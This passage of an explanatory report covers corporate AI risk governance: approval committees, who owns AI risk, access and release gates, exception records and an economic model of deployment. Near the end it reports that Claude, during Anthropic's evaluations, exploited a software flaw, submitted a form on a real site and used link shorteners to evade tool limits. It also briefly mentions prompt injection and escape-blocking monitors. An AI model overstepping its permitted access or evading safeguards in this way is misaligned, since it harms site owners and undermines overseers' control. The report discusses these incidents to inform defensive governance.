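One of them resembles the case of the sales agent. Copilot Cowork carries out office tasks for its user, including sending emails, and it qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act on its own. Microsoft's specialists identified prompt injection among the main risks. The product team then made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could matter a good deal, since a hurried salesperson might give blanket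 permission at the start. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

Microsoft can stop some deployments. For instance, when it wants to use another company's AI application, a use in one of its restricted categories "cannot proceed". Because this rule is set in advance, stopping the use doesn't depend on a committee being willing to refuse it. In a description of its practices for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which covers AI risk management, Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk from its most advanced models that it can't sufficiently reduce.

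An older trade-press article, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, also reports Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. It is less clear who at Microsoft makes the final decision when reviewers and a product team disagree. The company describes its Office of Responsible AI as providing oversight and guidance, which could mean anything from advice to a veto. Its headline figures count reviews, so they don't show how often a review ended in refusal.

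IBM's board has a similar structure, but its power to stop projects is less clearly stated. It dates from 2019 and is now called the Responsible Technology Board, according to IBM. Trained representatives in each business unit, called AI Ethics Focal Points, make the first assessment. They handle what they can and send harder cases to the board, and IBM then sets safeguards for each use.

IBM describes the board's mission as "governance and decision-making", which suggests more than advice. IBM's job advertisement *Governance and Enablement Officer* (2026) adds that the board has a charter and that its staff write guidance based on precedent to speed up "review and approvals" for business units. If units need approval, the board can presumably withhold it, but IBM's public accounts don't spell out what happens to a project after a refusal. IBM quotes the board's current co-chairs comparing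 governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us", but a security team would want to know whether the board can stop a project.

Neither company's process would work for AI security without changes. IBM's 2024 report quotes eight board members by name, none with a security title, though it doesn't list the full board. Microsoft's three triggers concern harm to people, and it handles much of its security work through a separate development process. An internal tool that exposed a company's product designs could be a serious security risk without meeting any of the three. A company that borrows these processes should add triggers for access to confidential data and for the ability to change other systems.

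### How committees delay low-risk tools

FinCo's committees could hold up projects, and did so too often. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee considered high-risk ones quarterly. A prototype of a low-risk agent that used no sensitive data took six months to be approved. Staff even needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, an internal tool that already blocked outgoing internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

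The committee was part of the problem, but project teams also had to satisfy the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams separately, because each had its own criteria. The AI policy had taken almost a year and involved hundreds of people, and was out of date by the time they finished it. Frustrated staff returned to unapproved tools, and AI suppliers began pitching directly to business leaders. Shadow AI spread more widely than before, and FinCo's board ordered an urgent redesign.

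If a committee receives 20 requests a month but has time to decide only six, its backlog grows by 14 a month. When the committee takes requests in order, the wait for a new request, in months, is the backlog divided by six.

| After | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 2.3 months |
| 3 months | 42 | 7 months |
| 6 months | 84 | 14 months |
| 12 months | 168 | 28 months |

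At that rate, a new request would face a six-month wait, like the one at FinCo, within the committee's first three months. Working faster in the same meeting would not help much. If six cases take two hours, each gets 20 minutes, and hearing all 20 cases in that time would leave six minutes for each.

Sorting works much better. If 75% of requests qualify for a pre-approved route, 15 of the 20 no longer need a meeting. The committee can handle six a month, so the remaining five don't add to the backlog. But at 65%, seven requests would remain and the backlog would grow by one a month. Even at 75%, the committee would fall behind again if the total rose above 24 requests a month.

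Sorting new requests doesn't clear the backlog. A committee with 84 cases waiting and one free slot a month would need seven years to review them all. If it sorted the backlog the same way, 63 cases would leave the queue and the other 21 would take 21 months, or less with a few extra meetings.

Pre-approval also carries risk. At 15 requests a month, 180 projects a year would go ahead without a committee decision, and if the form misjudged 5% of them, nine risky projects would get through. The later look-back therefore matters, and the pre-approved route should itself impose limits, such as allowing only approved tools and no customer records. Van der Meulen and colleagues also suggest tracking the time to a decision alongside the number of incidents, so that managers can see both downsides.

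The evidence that lighter governance works is weaker than its supporters sometimes claim. The briefing on FinCo describes the failure in detail but gives no before-and-after figures for the redesign. Secondary accounts say the redesign halved decision times and tripled the rate at which teams found new opportunities, but both figures come from van der Meulen's *Realizing Decentralized Economies of Scale* (2023), which used a 2022 survey of 342 organisational leaders. The survey was about letting teams make operational decisions in general, not about AI committees.

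In that survey, teams at large organisations that delegated decisions widely took an average of 244 days to identify and act on an opportunity, compared with 566 days at large centralised ones. But only 61 of the organisations had revenues of $3 billion or more, so the groups were small. Companies that trust their teams with decisions may also have better managers or simpler products, which could also explain their speed. The survey measured speed and financial results, so it can't show whether delegation led to more security failures. FinCo is good evidence that a slow committee can drive staff towards shadow AI, but it is only one company. The case for tiers rests more on the arithmetic than on measured results.

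### Whether a committee leaves nobody responsible

Critics also complain that a committee spreads responsibility until nobody holds it. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, discuss the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. They think generative AI makes the problem worse because other companies adapt and build on the original models. They are mainly concerned with chains of companies, but a committee can create the same problem within a single company.

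If the sales agent leaks customer records after seven people approved it, the head of sales can point to the approval. Each committee member can reply that the decision was joint, or that the risk fell outside their field. The committee itself can't be fired or have its pay cut. The head of sales may also have taken less care beforehand, assuming that seven experts would catch any mistake.

The usual answer is that the committee decides whether a project may go ahead, while one named risk owner, here the head of sales, remains accountable for the result. Every condition the committee imposes also needs a named person and a date. Xia and colleagues likewise treat clear roles as central to accountability, but their catalogue reviews published practices and doesn't test whether clear roles prevent harm.

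Recording who voted for what may not be enough because, as Xia and colleagues point out, accountability also needs someone who can impose consequences. The chief executive still has to act on the committee's minutes. If the head of sales launches an AI agent before meeting the committee's conditions and still collects a full bonus, the next sponsor will see that ignoring the conditions carried no penalty.

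Committee members should be accountable, mostly for the part they were there to judge. If the CISO declared the agent's database access safe and it wasn't, the CISO should answer for that advice. If the CISO voted against the project because the access was too broad, the minutes should record the objection and the majority's reason for rejecting it. Recording individual votes may make members more cautious and lengthen the review queue, but without a record, a CISO who was outvoted looks just as responsible for a leak as the colleagues who approved the agent.

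## Should one executive own AI risk?

A committee can decide whether a project goes ahead, but someone still has to answer for the result. Many executives aren't sure who makes decisions about AI. In a 2026 survey by the leadership consultancy Pearl Meyer, only 34% of C-suite executives said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes their company's AI decisions, as Gerut reported in *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (2026). Directors (53%) and managers below the C-suite (57%) were more likely to say so. The survey had only 116 respondents, so chance may explain part of the gap.

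Companies can make the CISO, a chief AI officer (CAIO) or a dedicated AI risk officer the owner of AI risk. They can also have each business leader own the risk in the systems they benefit from, or divide ownership and have the CISO coordinate. The British standards body BSI compared a similar range of arrangements and concluded that no single best one has emerged, and that the owner's power to act matters more than their job title.

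### The CISO as owner

The security department usually controls logins and monitors for attacks. It also rehearses its response to attacks, which Deloitte considers a natural basis for testing AI governance. A CISO who owned AI risk could spot a misbehaving agent, cut off its access and tell the board without waiting for another department. The CISO of a large American biopharmaceutical company told Deloitte that security teams once had "at least weeks" to deal with a new weakness, but that this is now "getting down to hours".

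Fairness is another reason to give the CISO the power to prevent breaches, since most organisations, judging by Fastly's survey, already hold the CISO responsible for them.

But much AI risk has little to do with security. If an AI sales agent offers customers a discount that doesn't exist, there is no attacker, and the CISO has no special knowledge of the problem. To own every such risk, a CISO would also need power over pricing and marketing, which few chief executives would grant. Without that power, the CISO would be formally accountable for risks they had no authority to control.

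### A CAIO or an AI risk officer

Ryan Whelan, who heads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, wants every company to have one fully empowered "responsible executive" for AI risk, as Alspach reported in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (2026). Whelan thinks that in most companies, discussion of security lags behind that of business benefits. If one person examined the risks every day and reported regularly to the board, directors would hear about the risks and benefits at the same time. The executive could be the CISO or someone else, provided the board and the other executives fully support the appointment.

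Whelan admits that whoever holds the role may face an "uphill battle", because the job is to ask colleagues to slow down. Whelan suggests drawing on the general counsel and the chief risk officer. Accenture sells advice on AI and security, and in the interview Whelan argues from experience and gives no data.

A single owner can also see how risks add up. Suppose 30 departments each run an AI agent with a 1% yearly chance of a serious leak. Each department head sees a small risk, but if the agents fail independently, the company has about a 26% chance of at least one leak a year. If all 30 agents use the same supplier's model, one flaw could expose them all at once. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess their models both individually and together, partly because several models may depend on the same data or assumptions.

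A CAIO is a less obvious choice than a risk officer to own AI risk, because a CAIO usually leads the company's AI strategy too. The same person would both promote new systems and own their risks. Whelan compares managing AI risk to using a car's brakes intelligently. Since a driver also controls the accelerator, the comparison fits a CAIO with both jobs better than a separate risk officer.

Surveys differ on how many companies have a CAIO. IBM (2026), which sells AI products and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders and found that 76% of organisations had one, up from 26% a year earlier. Verdantix, a research firm that sells its analysis, interviewed 306 senior leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy and put the figure at about 48% (*Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth*, 2026). Its figure reached 83% in finance and 73% in business services, so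 a different mix of industries could explain much of the gap.

Only 4% of Verdantix's respondents named the CAIO as the final decision-maker on major AI investments, compared with 40% for the chief executive and 23% for the CIO or head of IT. If the 4% is a share of all respondents, about one in twelve companies with a CAIO gives that officer the final say.

However, investment decisions are separate from risk decisions, so a CAIO with no control over a $20 million budget might still be able to stop an unsafe release. Chief executives also tend to decide on large investments of any kind, which makes the 4% figure weaker evidence against the role than it seems. Verdantix attributes the figure to the immaturity of the role, whose duties vary widely. A board that wants its CAIO to own AI risk should therefore specify which decisions the CAIO can make, or the CAIO may end up with the same problem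 as the CISO.

### The business leader who benefits

The head of sales knows what the sales agent could earn, controls a budget that could pay for repairs and can change how the team uses the agent. No central executive has all three advantages. Making business leaders the owners also works better when there are many systems, because one executive who owned the risk of 200 AI systems would have little more than one working day a year for each.

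The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models. It recommends that executives, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks created by the activities they run and delegate parts of that responsibility to the managers of particular products or research areas. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, but its reasoning also applies to a sales department.

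Business leaders may not be ready for the job. In IBM's survey, 85% of respondents said all heads of functions must become technology experts in their own field, which suggests that many are not yet. But 79% said they were already decentralising decisions.

Even an expert head of sales would have reason to accept too much risk, because the whole company would pay for a leak. A limit on the risk each leader may accept would help. For instance, the head of sales might accept risks with a possible loss of up to $500,000 and refer anything larger to the chief executive. A leak by the agent in the earlier example could cost $15 million, so the chief executive would decide whether to accept that risk.

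This model also works badly for AI features that suppliers switch on unasked, since no single leader benefits enough to volunteer as their owner.

### Divided ownership, with the CISO as coordinator

Deloitte would make the CISO a coordinator. It argues that AI risk spans security, operations, data, compliance, suppliers and finance, so no single department can manage all of it. The CISO would help to define the security controls and the rules for escalating problems, without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome".

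Deloitte proposes three owners for each significant use of AI. For the sales agent, the head of sales would be the business owner and decide whether the benefits justified the risk. An engineering manager might be the technical owner and keep the database connection limited to the right records. The risk oversight owner, perhaps from the security or risk department, would check that both were doing their jobs. Deloitte doesn't define the roles in this much detail, so a company would have to define them itself.

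This arrangement makes good use of what each department knows, and it gives the CISO something concrete to report. Deloitte suggests tracking the share of AI agents that have an owner and how long it takes to revoke an agent's access. If only 40 of a company's 50 agents have owners, the CISO can give the chief executive a list of the other ten.

Deloitte's survey of technology leaders is better evidence that departments need to coordinate than that the proposed solution would work. Only 11% called legal, compliance and risk departments critical to achieving their objectives, although 63% said their reliance on suppliers had grown over the past year. These results suggest that companies need to involve their lawyers earlier. But the survey doesn't show that a CISO can make other departments cooperate, and it didn't include the business heads who would have to accept ownership.

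With three owners, each may also assume that another is in charge. To avoid this, Deloitte suggests one accountable owner for the outcome of each use, presumably the business owner, but it leaves companies to settle who prevails when the owners disagree. If the head of sales wants the agent to send emails and the risk oversight owner wants it only to draft them, a coordinator can call a meeting but has no authority to decide.

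### The case for separating owner and challenger

These models differ mainly on whether the person who challenges a risk should also own it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the two roles should be separate. Their framework is for developers of the most advanced AI and draws on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

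In their scheme, named senior managers own the risks and decide whether to proceed, following rules set in advance. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process, advises those managers and questions their reasoning, but "is importantly not a risk owner". The board and the internal auditors have much the same roles as in the three lines model.

Campos and colleagues want this separation because deadlines and performance targets can lead managers to neglect safety. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch can judge the same evidence more impartially. Separation also makes it easier to admit mistakes. If the CISO accepts the sales agent's risk in March and discovers in June that the agent can read far too many records, reporting the problem means admitting a bad decision. A CISO who had only advised the head of sales would have less to lose by reporting it.

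The European Commission's chapter similarly states that the executive who monitors a risk "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that may produce it.

These arguments count against giving AI risk to the CISO, or to a CAIO who also promotes AI, but they count less against Whelan's proposal. The executive Whelan proposes, who examines risks daily, asks colleagues to slow down and reports to the board, would do much of what Campos and colleagues expect of a chief risk officer. But Whelan wants this executive fully empowered to keep the use of AI in check, while Campos and colleagues leave the decisions to the managers.

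### What AI developers have put in writing

Few AI developers describe such a separation in their published safety policies. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 developers' policies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A criterion scored 0% if the policy didn't mention it and 100% if the commitment was exemplary. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A policy that combined the best commitments from all 12 would have scored 75%.

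| Part of risk governance | Highest score | Scores across the 12 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six developers) | Ten scored 50% or more |
| Named risk owners | 75% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| **Executive risk officer** | 75% (Anthropic) | **Eight scored 0%** |
| **People who challenge management** | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | **Seven scored 10% or less** |
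| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |

Most developers had documented how they make decisions, but few specified who may challenge them. Anthropic had gone furthest with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer was meant to make risk decisions or to challenge them. Anthropic did promise that staff could take complaints about the officer to members of the board.

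The study rated published documents, which may differ from what companies do. A developer might have a strong risk department that it never describes, or might break its promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. Anthropic also issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, replacing the one the study assessed.

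SaferAI staff wrote the study and took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which SaferAI also produced. SaferAI had also helped the technology company G42 write its policy, which came second on governance with 38%. The scores therefore measure how closely each policy follows SaferAI's preferred model, not whether that model makes AI safer. The policies also deal with catastrophic risks from advanced models, which are very different from enterprise security problems such as a leaked customer list.

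### Is a challenger without a veto powerless?

OpenAI's policy illustrates the usual complaint about separating the two jobs. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and Stelling and colleagues scored it 90% as an advisory committee. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions and can do so without the group's participation.

US bank regulators ask for "effective challenge" to try to stop managers from ignoring their advisers. The Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who bring about appropriate changes, so a warning that managers ignore would not qualify. These experts need independence and enough standing in the organisation to influence others.

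Outsiders can't easily judge whether someone has enough standing, and the regulators now give less guidance on how to provide it. In April 2026 they replaced their older rules with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new text omits the earlier detail on separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The consultancy KPMG adds that the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so it wouldn't apply to a bank's AI sales agent.

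A veto would give the CISO real power to challenge AI projects, but it would also make the CISO a part-owner of their risk. After a leak, the board would ask why the CISO hadn't used the veto, so the CISO would have reason to block too many projects beforehand and to play down mistakes afterwards. Separating challenge from ownership is supposed to remove these incentives.

Setting limits in advance can avoid much of this problem. Campos and colleagues want developers to define measurable safety levels before training a model, and to pause development if their protections fall short. A company could apply the same idea to the sales agent by barring it from emailing customers unsupervised until it has withstood 300 varied test attacks without disclosing a record. Passing would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar attacks would succeed. The CISO would run the test,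 and a failure would stop the launch even if the head of sales objected. If the agent passed, the head of sales would decide whether to launch it and would own the remaining risk.

Nobody can set limits for dangers they haven't foreseen, and attackers may try something the test left out. In such cases, the CISO could be allowed to pause a launch for, say, five working days while the chief executive decides. This is weaker than a veto, but it prevents the head of sales from ignoring the warning. At OpenAI, the board can reverse a decision by the leadership, though how much that helps depends on whether the board hears of the objection in time.

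The case for having one executive run the risk management process is therefore stronger than the case for having one executive own all the risks. The head of sales would own the sales agent's risk, and the CISO would challenge the head of sales's decisions about it on security grounds. A chief risk officer or AI risk officer would make sure that every system has an owner and track the combined risk. Without such an officer, the CISO could do this job too, because it doesn't involve accepting risks on anyone's behalf. This conclusion rests on reasoning about incentives, since none of these sources compares results under different ownership arrangements.

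Small companies may not have enough executives to separate the jobs. The European Commission's chapter allows for this. Small developers need only assign monitoring to at least one executive, and the chapter does not repeat the ban on that executive running the business activities that create the risk. A company with 60 employees might reasonably let its CISO own AI risk and ask an outside director to question the CISO's decisions every quarter.

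## Which controls make a governance decision enforceable?

Suppose the committee at the office-equipment company rules that the sales agent may draft emails but not send them, and the head of sales, who owns the risk, agrees. Three weeks later, an engineer who hasn't seen the committee's minutes connects the agent to the mail system through an account with permission to send. The agent can now send emails, even though nobody meant to defy the committee.

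*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) uses the term "policy drift" for cases where a company has a written rule but nobody has implemented it in the accounts, tools and search systems that the AI uses. Sure, an independent researcher, proposes technical checks to close this gap, as a reference model rather than a tested product.

A governance decision is hard to ignore when the project needs something that only the approver can supply, such as a payment or a working login. Otherwise, the team can go ahead without approval.

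### Six gates between a ruling and a running system

The table shows a typical arrangement, though companies differ on who operates each gate.

| Gate | Who operates it | Evidence it requires | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Procurement and finance | A named risk owner, the data the tool will receive, a security review | Procurement issues no order and finance rejects the invoice |
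| Contract | Legal | Agreed terms on data use, deletion, incidents and product changes | Nobody with signing power signs |
| Data access | The data's owner, through the data team | The purpose, the list of records, an end date | The system cannot read the records |
| Accounts and credentials | IT or the security team | A human owner for each account, the actions it needs, an end date | The person or agent gets no working login |
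| Release | Engineering | Test results, proof that the team has met every condition, any signed risk acceptance | The new version stays in the test environment |
| Suspension | A named duty officer in security | A credible sign of harm; for a restart, proof of a repair | The system stays off |

### Purchases and contracts

The purchase gate works best when the purchasing software blocks any order that lacks a review number. The gate should use the committee's triggers rather than a price threshold.

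Procurement approval fails as a control when employees can buy AI tools without it. An employee can pay by company card, and a subscription that renews automatically may not come back to procurement for years. Finance can check card statements each month for payments to AI suppliers, but by then the department has used the tool for weeks and will argue for keeping it. These checks also miss free tools, which involve no payment.

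The contract gate determines what the company can later demand from a supplier. The security team can't switch off a supplier's new AI feature if the product has no off switch, and it can't investigate a leak if the supplier keeps the logs. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the guide to the scheme US federal agencies follow, calls for providers to give customers the information they need to judge the risk and to tell them about significant changes.

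A small company often can't negotiate such terms with a large supplier, but it can add its own protection, such as removing names from records before sending them. NIST likewise suggests that agencies add protection when a provider declines a request. The contract gate is also weak because a clause can't by itself stop the supplier from breaking it. If the supplier doesn't delete data as promised, the company may have a claim for damages, but the supplier still has the data.

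### Data access

Many AI search tools pick the documents closest in meaning to the question. Sure points out that this can turn up material the user has no right to see. The remedy is to check the user's permission for that purpose at every search, and to leave out or redact whatever the user isn't allowed to read.

Each check should record the query, who or what made it, which document versions the system considered, and why it allowed, refused or redacted them. After a leak, the security team could then tell whether the check failed or somebody had given permission too freely.

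In ordinary use, this gate often fails because the agent has wider rights than the person using it. Sure describes a customer-support agent that calls a tool with broader permissions than its user has. In the office-equipment company, a junior salesperson who can't open another region's accounts might ask the agent about them instead. Access can also persist through notes the agent stores between conversations. If the data team withdraws access to a folder in June, the agent may still have notes it took from that folder in May, unless the notes have an expiry date too.

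### Accounts and credentials for people and agents

An AI agent should have its own account, a named employee responsible for it, and only the permissions its task needs. If a governance committee rules that a sales agent may draft emails but not send them, an administrator can enforce the ruling in a minute, provided the mail system lets administrators grant the two permissions separately. Once the agent's account has no permission to send, a prompt injection can't make the agent send anything through that account, however it is worded.

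*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. It also cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. Without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no incident, the 97% is weak evidence that missing controls caused the incidents, because organisations without incidents may have lacked them just as often.

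The other common failure is leaving accounts open for agents that are no longer used. When an employee leaves, HR normally tells IT, which disables their login. Nobody sends such a notice when a team abandons an agent, so its credentials keep working until someone remembers them. Putting an end date on every agent account is a crude but effective fix, because the account expires unless its owner asks for more time.

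### Release

Engineers usually release software through an automated pipeline, which tests each new version and then puts it into use. The company can add a check that blocks a release unless the approval and the test results are on file. Engineering operates the pipeline, but the security team should control the check, because otherwise a manager facing a deadline could switch it off.

Every release pipeline with an approval gate needs an emergency route for urgent repairs, and teams learn to use it for other releases. If a company releases 50 versions a year and sends 20 through the emergency route, the gate applies to only 30. A monthly count of emergency releases, with the name of whoever authorised each one, discourages this misuse.

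Changes made outside the pipeline also bypass the gate. For example, an engineer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a settings page, and this may have as large an effect as new code. The federal guide lists changes that may call for a fresh decision, including an upgraded application, a new way of processing information and a change in the types of information involved. Rewritten instructions would often count as a new way of processing information, even if they never go through the pipeline.

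### Suspending a running system

The duty officer should need much less evidence to stop an agent than the committee needs to approve one. In the earlier examples, the sales agent earned $200,000 a year, or about $100 per working hour, and a leak could cost $15 million. Switching the agent off for an eight-hour day costs $800, which is worth paying to avert even a 1-in-19,000 chance of a leak. The calculation would be different for an agent that runs a hospital's admissions or a factory, because stopping it would itself do harm.

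A company may discover during its first emergency that it can't shut down an AI agent. The agent may run on a supplier's computers, or it may have three sets of credentials when the duty officer knows about only two. Rehearsing a shutdown twice a year would reveal these problems before an emergency.

Some controls have to stop software automatically, because it can do a lot of damage before anybody reads an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into types) that monitors the company's AI models during tests. If a model tries aggressively to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

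In October 2026 Anthropic withdrew a whole category of access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of unintended action by the company's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

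Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The link-shortening case helps explain the appeal of such a broad measure, because a model may find a way around a limit inside a tool but can't reach a live website without a connection.

A suspension also needs a rule for restarting. Anthropic paused some AI training after earlier incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security exit criteria before returning to their previous roles. Without such criteria, the timing of a restart tends to depend on commercial pressure rather than on whether the problem has been fixed.

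### The federal authorisation to operate

Any of these gates can require a signed risk acceptance when a team wants to proceed with a known weakness. The most developed version is the authorisation to operate, which a US federal authorising official must sign before a system may start running.

The system's owner first assembles the evidence. The authorising official then assesses the risk with the agency's senior information security officer, who is roughly its CISO, and decides which weaknesses the owner must fix before the official accepts the risk. A deputy can help with the analysis, but only the authorising official can accept the risk. NIST says this acceptance "cannot be delegated to other officials".

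An approval comes with conditions and usually an expiry date. The owner must acknowledge and carry out the conditions, and the approving official must keep checking that the owner does so. Weaknesses the official accepts stay in the assessment reports, so a later reader can see what the official knew.

If the official refuses approval, a new system does not start, and if the system is already running, "all activity is halted". The official can also withdraw an earlier approval, for example when the owner breaks its conditions or lets the monitoring lapse. Few corporate committees have this much power, because they can usually refuse only projects that haven't started.

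The scheme also covers what happens when the person who signed leaves, which private companies often overlook. The new official reviews the file and, if satisfied, signs again, which formally transfers accountability. Otherwise, the official can impose new conditions or reopen the decision. In a company without this rule, a head of sales who took over in June could fairly say that a predecessor had accepted the risk in March.

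For cloud services and other shared systems, an agency can issue a shorter authorisation to use, which relies on the review by the federal body that authorised the service. The agency still accepts the risk to its own information. An agency with strong monitoring can also replace the expiry date with regular reviews and an immediate review after events such as a new threat or a major change. Ongoing review suits AI products fairly well because suppliers may change them several times a year.

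Several officials may also authorise a system jointly and share accountability for it. This makes sense when two agencies fund the system, but, as with a committee, each signatory can blame the others.

The scheme doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. At CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, the authorising official is the chief information officer, so the executive responsible for delivering IT also decides whether its risks are acceptable. A private company that copies the federal form should consider more carefully who signs it.

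### An exception record for the sales agent

The previous section proposed that the sales agent should withstand 300 test attacks before emailing customers unsupervised. Suppose the test will finish on 20 March, but the spring sales campaign begins on 2 March and the head of sales doesn't want to wait. The company holds records on 40,000 customers, and leaking them all would cost $15 million, or $375 per customer. The head of sales is allowed to accept risks of up to $500,000.

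| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule set aside | No unsupervised emails to customers before the agent passes the attack test |
| Reason | The campaign starts 18 days before the test ends |
| Risk | A hostile email could make the agent send customer records to a stranger. Greatest expected loss: 800 records, about $300,000 |
| Risk owner | Head of sales |
| Compensating controls | The data team limits the agent to 800 customers. Engineering caps it at 50 emails an hour. Security monitors outgoing mail and can switch the agent off |
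| Security advice | The CISO recommends waiting for the test |
| Signature | Head of sales, 27 February |
| **Expiry** | **31 March, when the account loses its permission to send** |
| Earlier end | Any misdirected customer record, or a change of model by the supplier |

A compensating control is a substitute protection that reduces the risk while the team sets the normal rule aside. Here, the limit of 800 customers matters most because it brings the possible loss within the authority of the head of sales. If the agent could read all 40,000 records, the chief executive would have to sign. The $300,000 is a rough figure because some costs of a leak, such as the investigation, hardly depend on its size.

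Suppose an attacker obtains 600 records on 12 March. The exception record shows the board that the CISO advised waiting and that the head of sales chose to go ahead, knowing what could happen, so the head of sales has to explain that choice. Without the record, the board would probably begin by asking the CISO why an untested agent was writing to customers.

When the head of sales signs to accept a risk, other teams remain accountable for their own controls. If an alert about the outgoing mail sat unread for two days, the CISO is accountable, because security was responsible for monitoring. If the attacker got 30,000 records because the data team never applied the limit, the head of sales can reasonably say that they had accepted a different risk. For the same reason, an entry that reads "security risk: high" transfers very little responsibility, since nobody can knowingly accept a danger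 that the form doesn't describe.

Exceptions go wrong mainly by becoming permanent. A company that grants five a month, each for two months, has about ten open at any time, but if none expires, it has 60 after a year, and few people will remember what most were for. An expiry date in a spreadsheet relies on someone looking at it, so the sales agent's permission to send should end automatically. Anyone who wants an extension then needs a new signature.

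The signing limit needs to apply to the total of an owner's open exceptions as well as to each one. A head of sales with six open exceptions of $300,000 each has accepted a possible loss of $1.8 million, even though each exception is under the $500,000 limit.

### Why limiting access can allow more AI

Choi's economic model from April 2026 gives a reason why access limits may eventually let a company use more AI. Business leaders tend to see these limits as a drawback, and the company in the example did give something up by restricting its agent to 800 customers.

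In the model, a company chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d). It takes three other things as given: the capability of the AI (θ), the company's readiness to use it well (μ), and the severity of the loss when an attack succeeds (λ). Its expected profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit from AI, and the second is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from attacks, which is the chance of a successful attack, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. The last is security spending.

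The damage term includes θ, the system's capability, because Choi assumes that companies get value from more capable systems by giving them more data, more connections and more freedom to act. An attacker who takes over a more capable system can therefore do more harm.

When λθ is greater than 1, the company does best to spend α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. Security spending and expected losses together then come to α(2√(λθ) − 1), and the most profitable level of deployment is

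α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Greater capability raises both the first term and the amount subtracted at the end. If λ is above 1, the subtraction grows faster until θ reaches λ, so better AI makes the company deploy less. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Once θ passes λ, deployment rises again. If λ is 1 or below, greater capability never reduces deployment.

The table applies the formula to a company with λ = 4 and μ = 5. In the last column, the damage term uses a fixed access level of 1 instead of θ.

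| Capability (θ) | Deployment with no cyber risk | **Access grows with capability** | **Access stays fixed** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | **3** | **3** |
| 4 | 9 | **2** | **6** |
| 9 | 14 | **3** | **11** |
| 16 | 21 | **6** | **18** |

If access grows with capability, the company cuts its deployment from 3 to 2 when capability rises from 1 to 4, and its profit falls from 4.5 to 2, so it would do better to keep the older system. If access stays fixed, the same improvement doubles deployment and raises profit to 18. Better containment, such as keeping customer records in separate databases, also helps. If it reduced λ from 4 to 1, deployment would rise with capability even when access grew too, from 5 to 6, then 9, then 14.

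The last column is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the expense of keeping an agent's access fixed and the productivity lost by not letting that access grow. An agent that can only draft emails, for example, saves less time than one that sends them. Choi does recognise that rebuilding access controls gets steeply more expensive, so a company may sensibly leave part of the problem unsolved.

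The model also covers only cases in which capability and access are linked, and Choi doesn't claim that this link holds for all AI. The surveys on excessive privileges are consistent with the link but don't establish it. The model assumes that the company cares only about average losses, and Choi expects that the paradox would occur over a wider range for a more cautious company. It also treats severity as fixed in the short run, since a company can hire more analysts this quarter but can't redesign all its databases. Choi leaves out cases in which the possible loss is so severe that the company would use no AI. The model therefore shows that the paradox can happen, but not how many companies face it.

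The model's most questionable assumption for a discussion of gates is that one decision-maker weighs all the benefits against all the losses. A department that bore only a tenth of the damage would act as if λ were 0.4. At a capability of 4 with growing access, it would want a deployment of about 7.5, while the company as a whole would want 2. The company in the model limits deployment voluntarily, but in a real company somebody has to restrain the department, and the data and credential gates are the most direct way to do that.

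### Do strict gates drive staff to unapproved tools?

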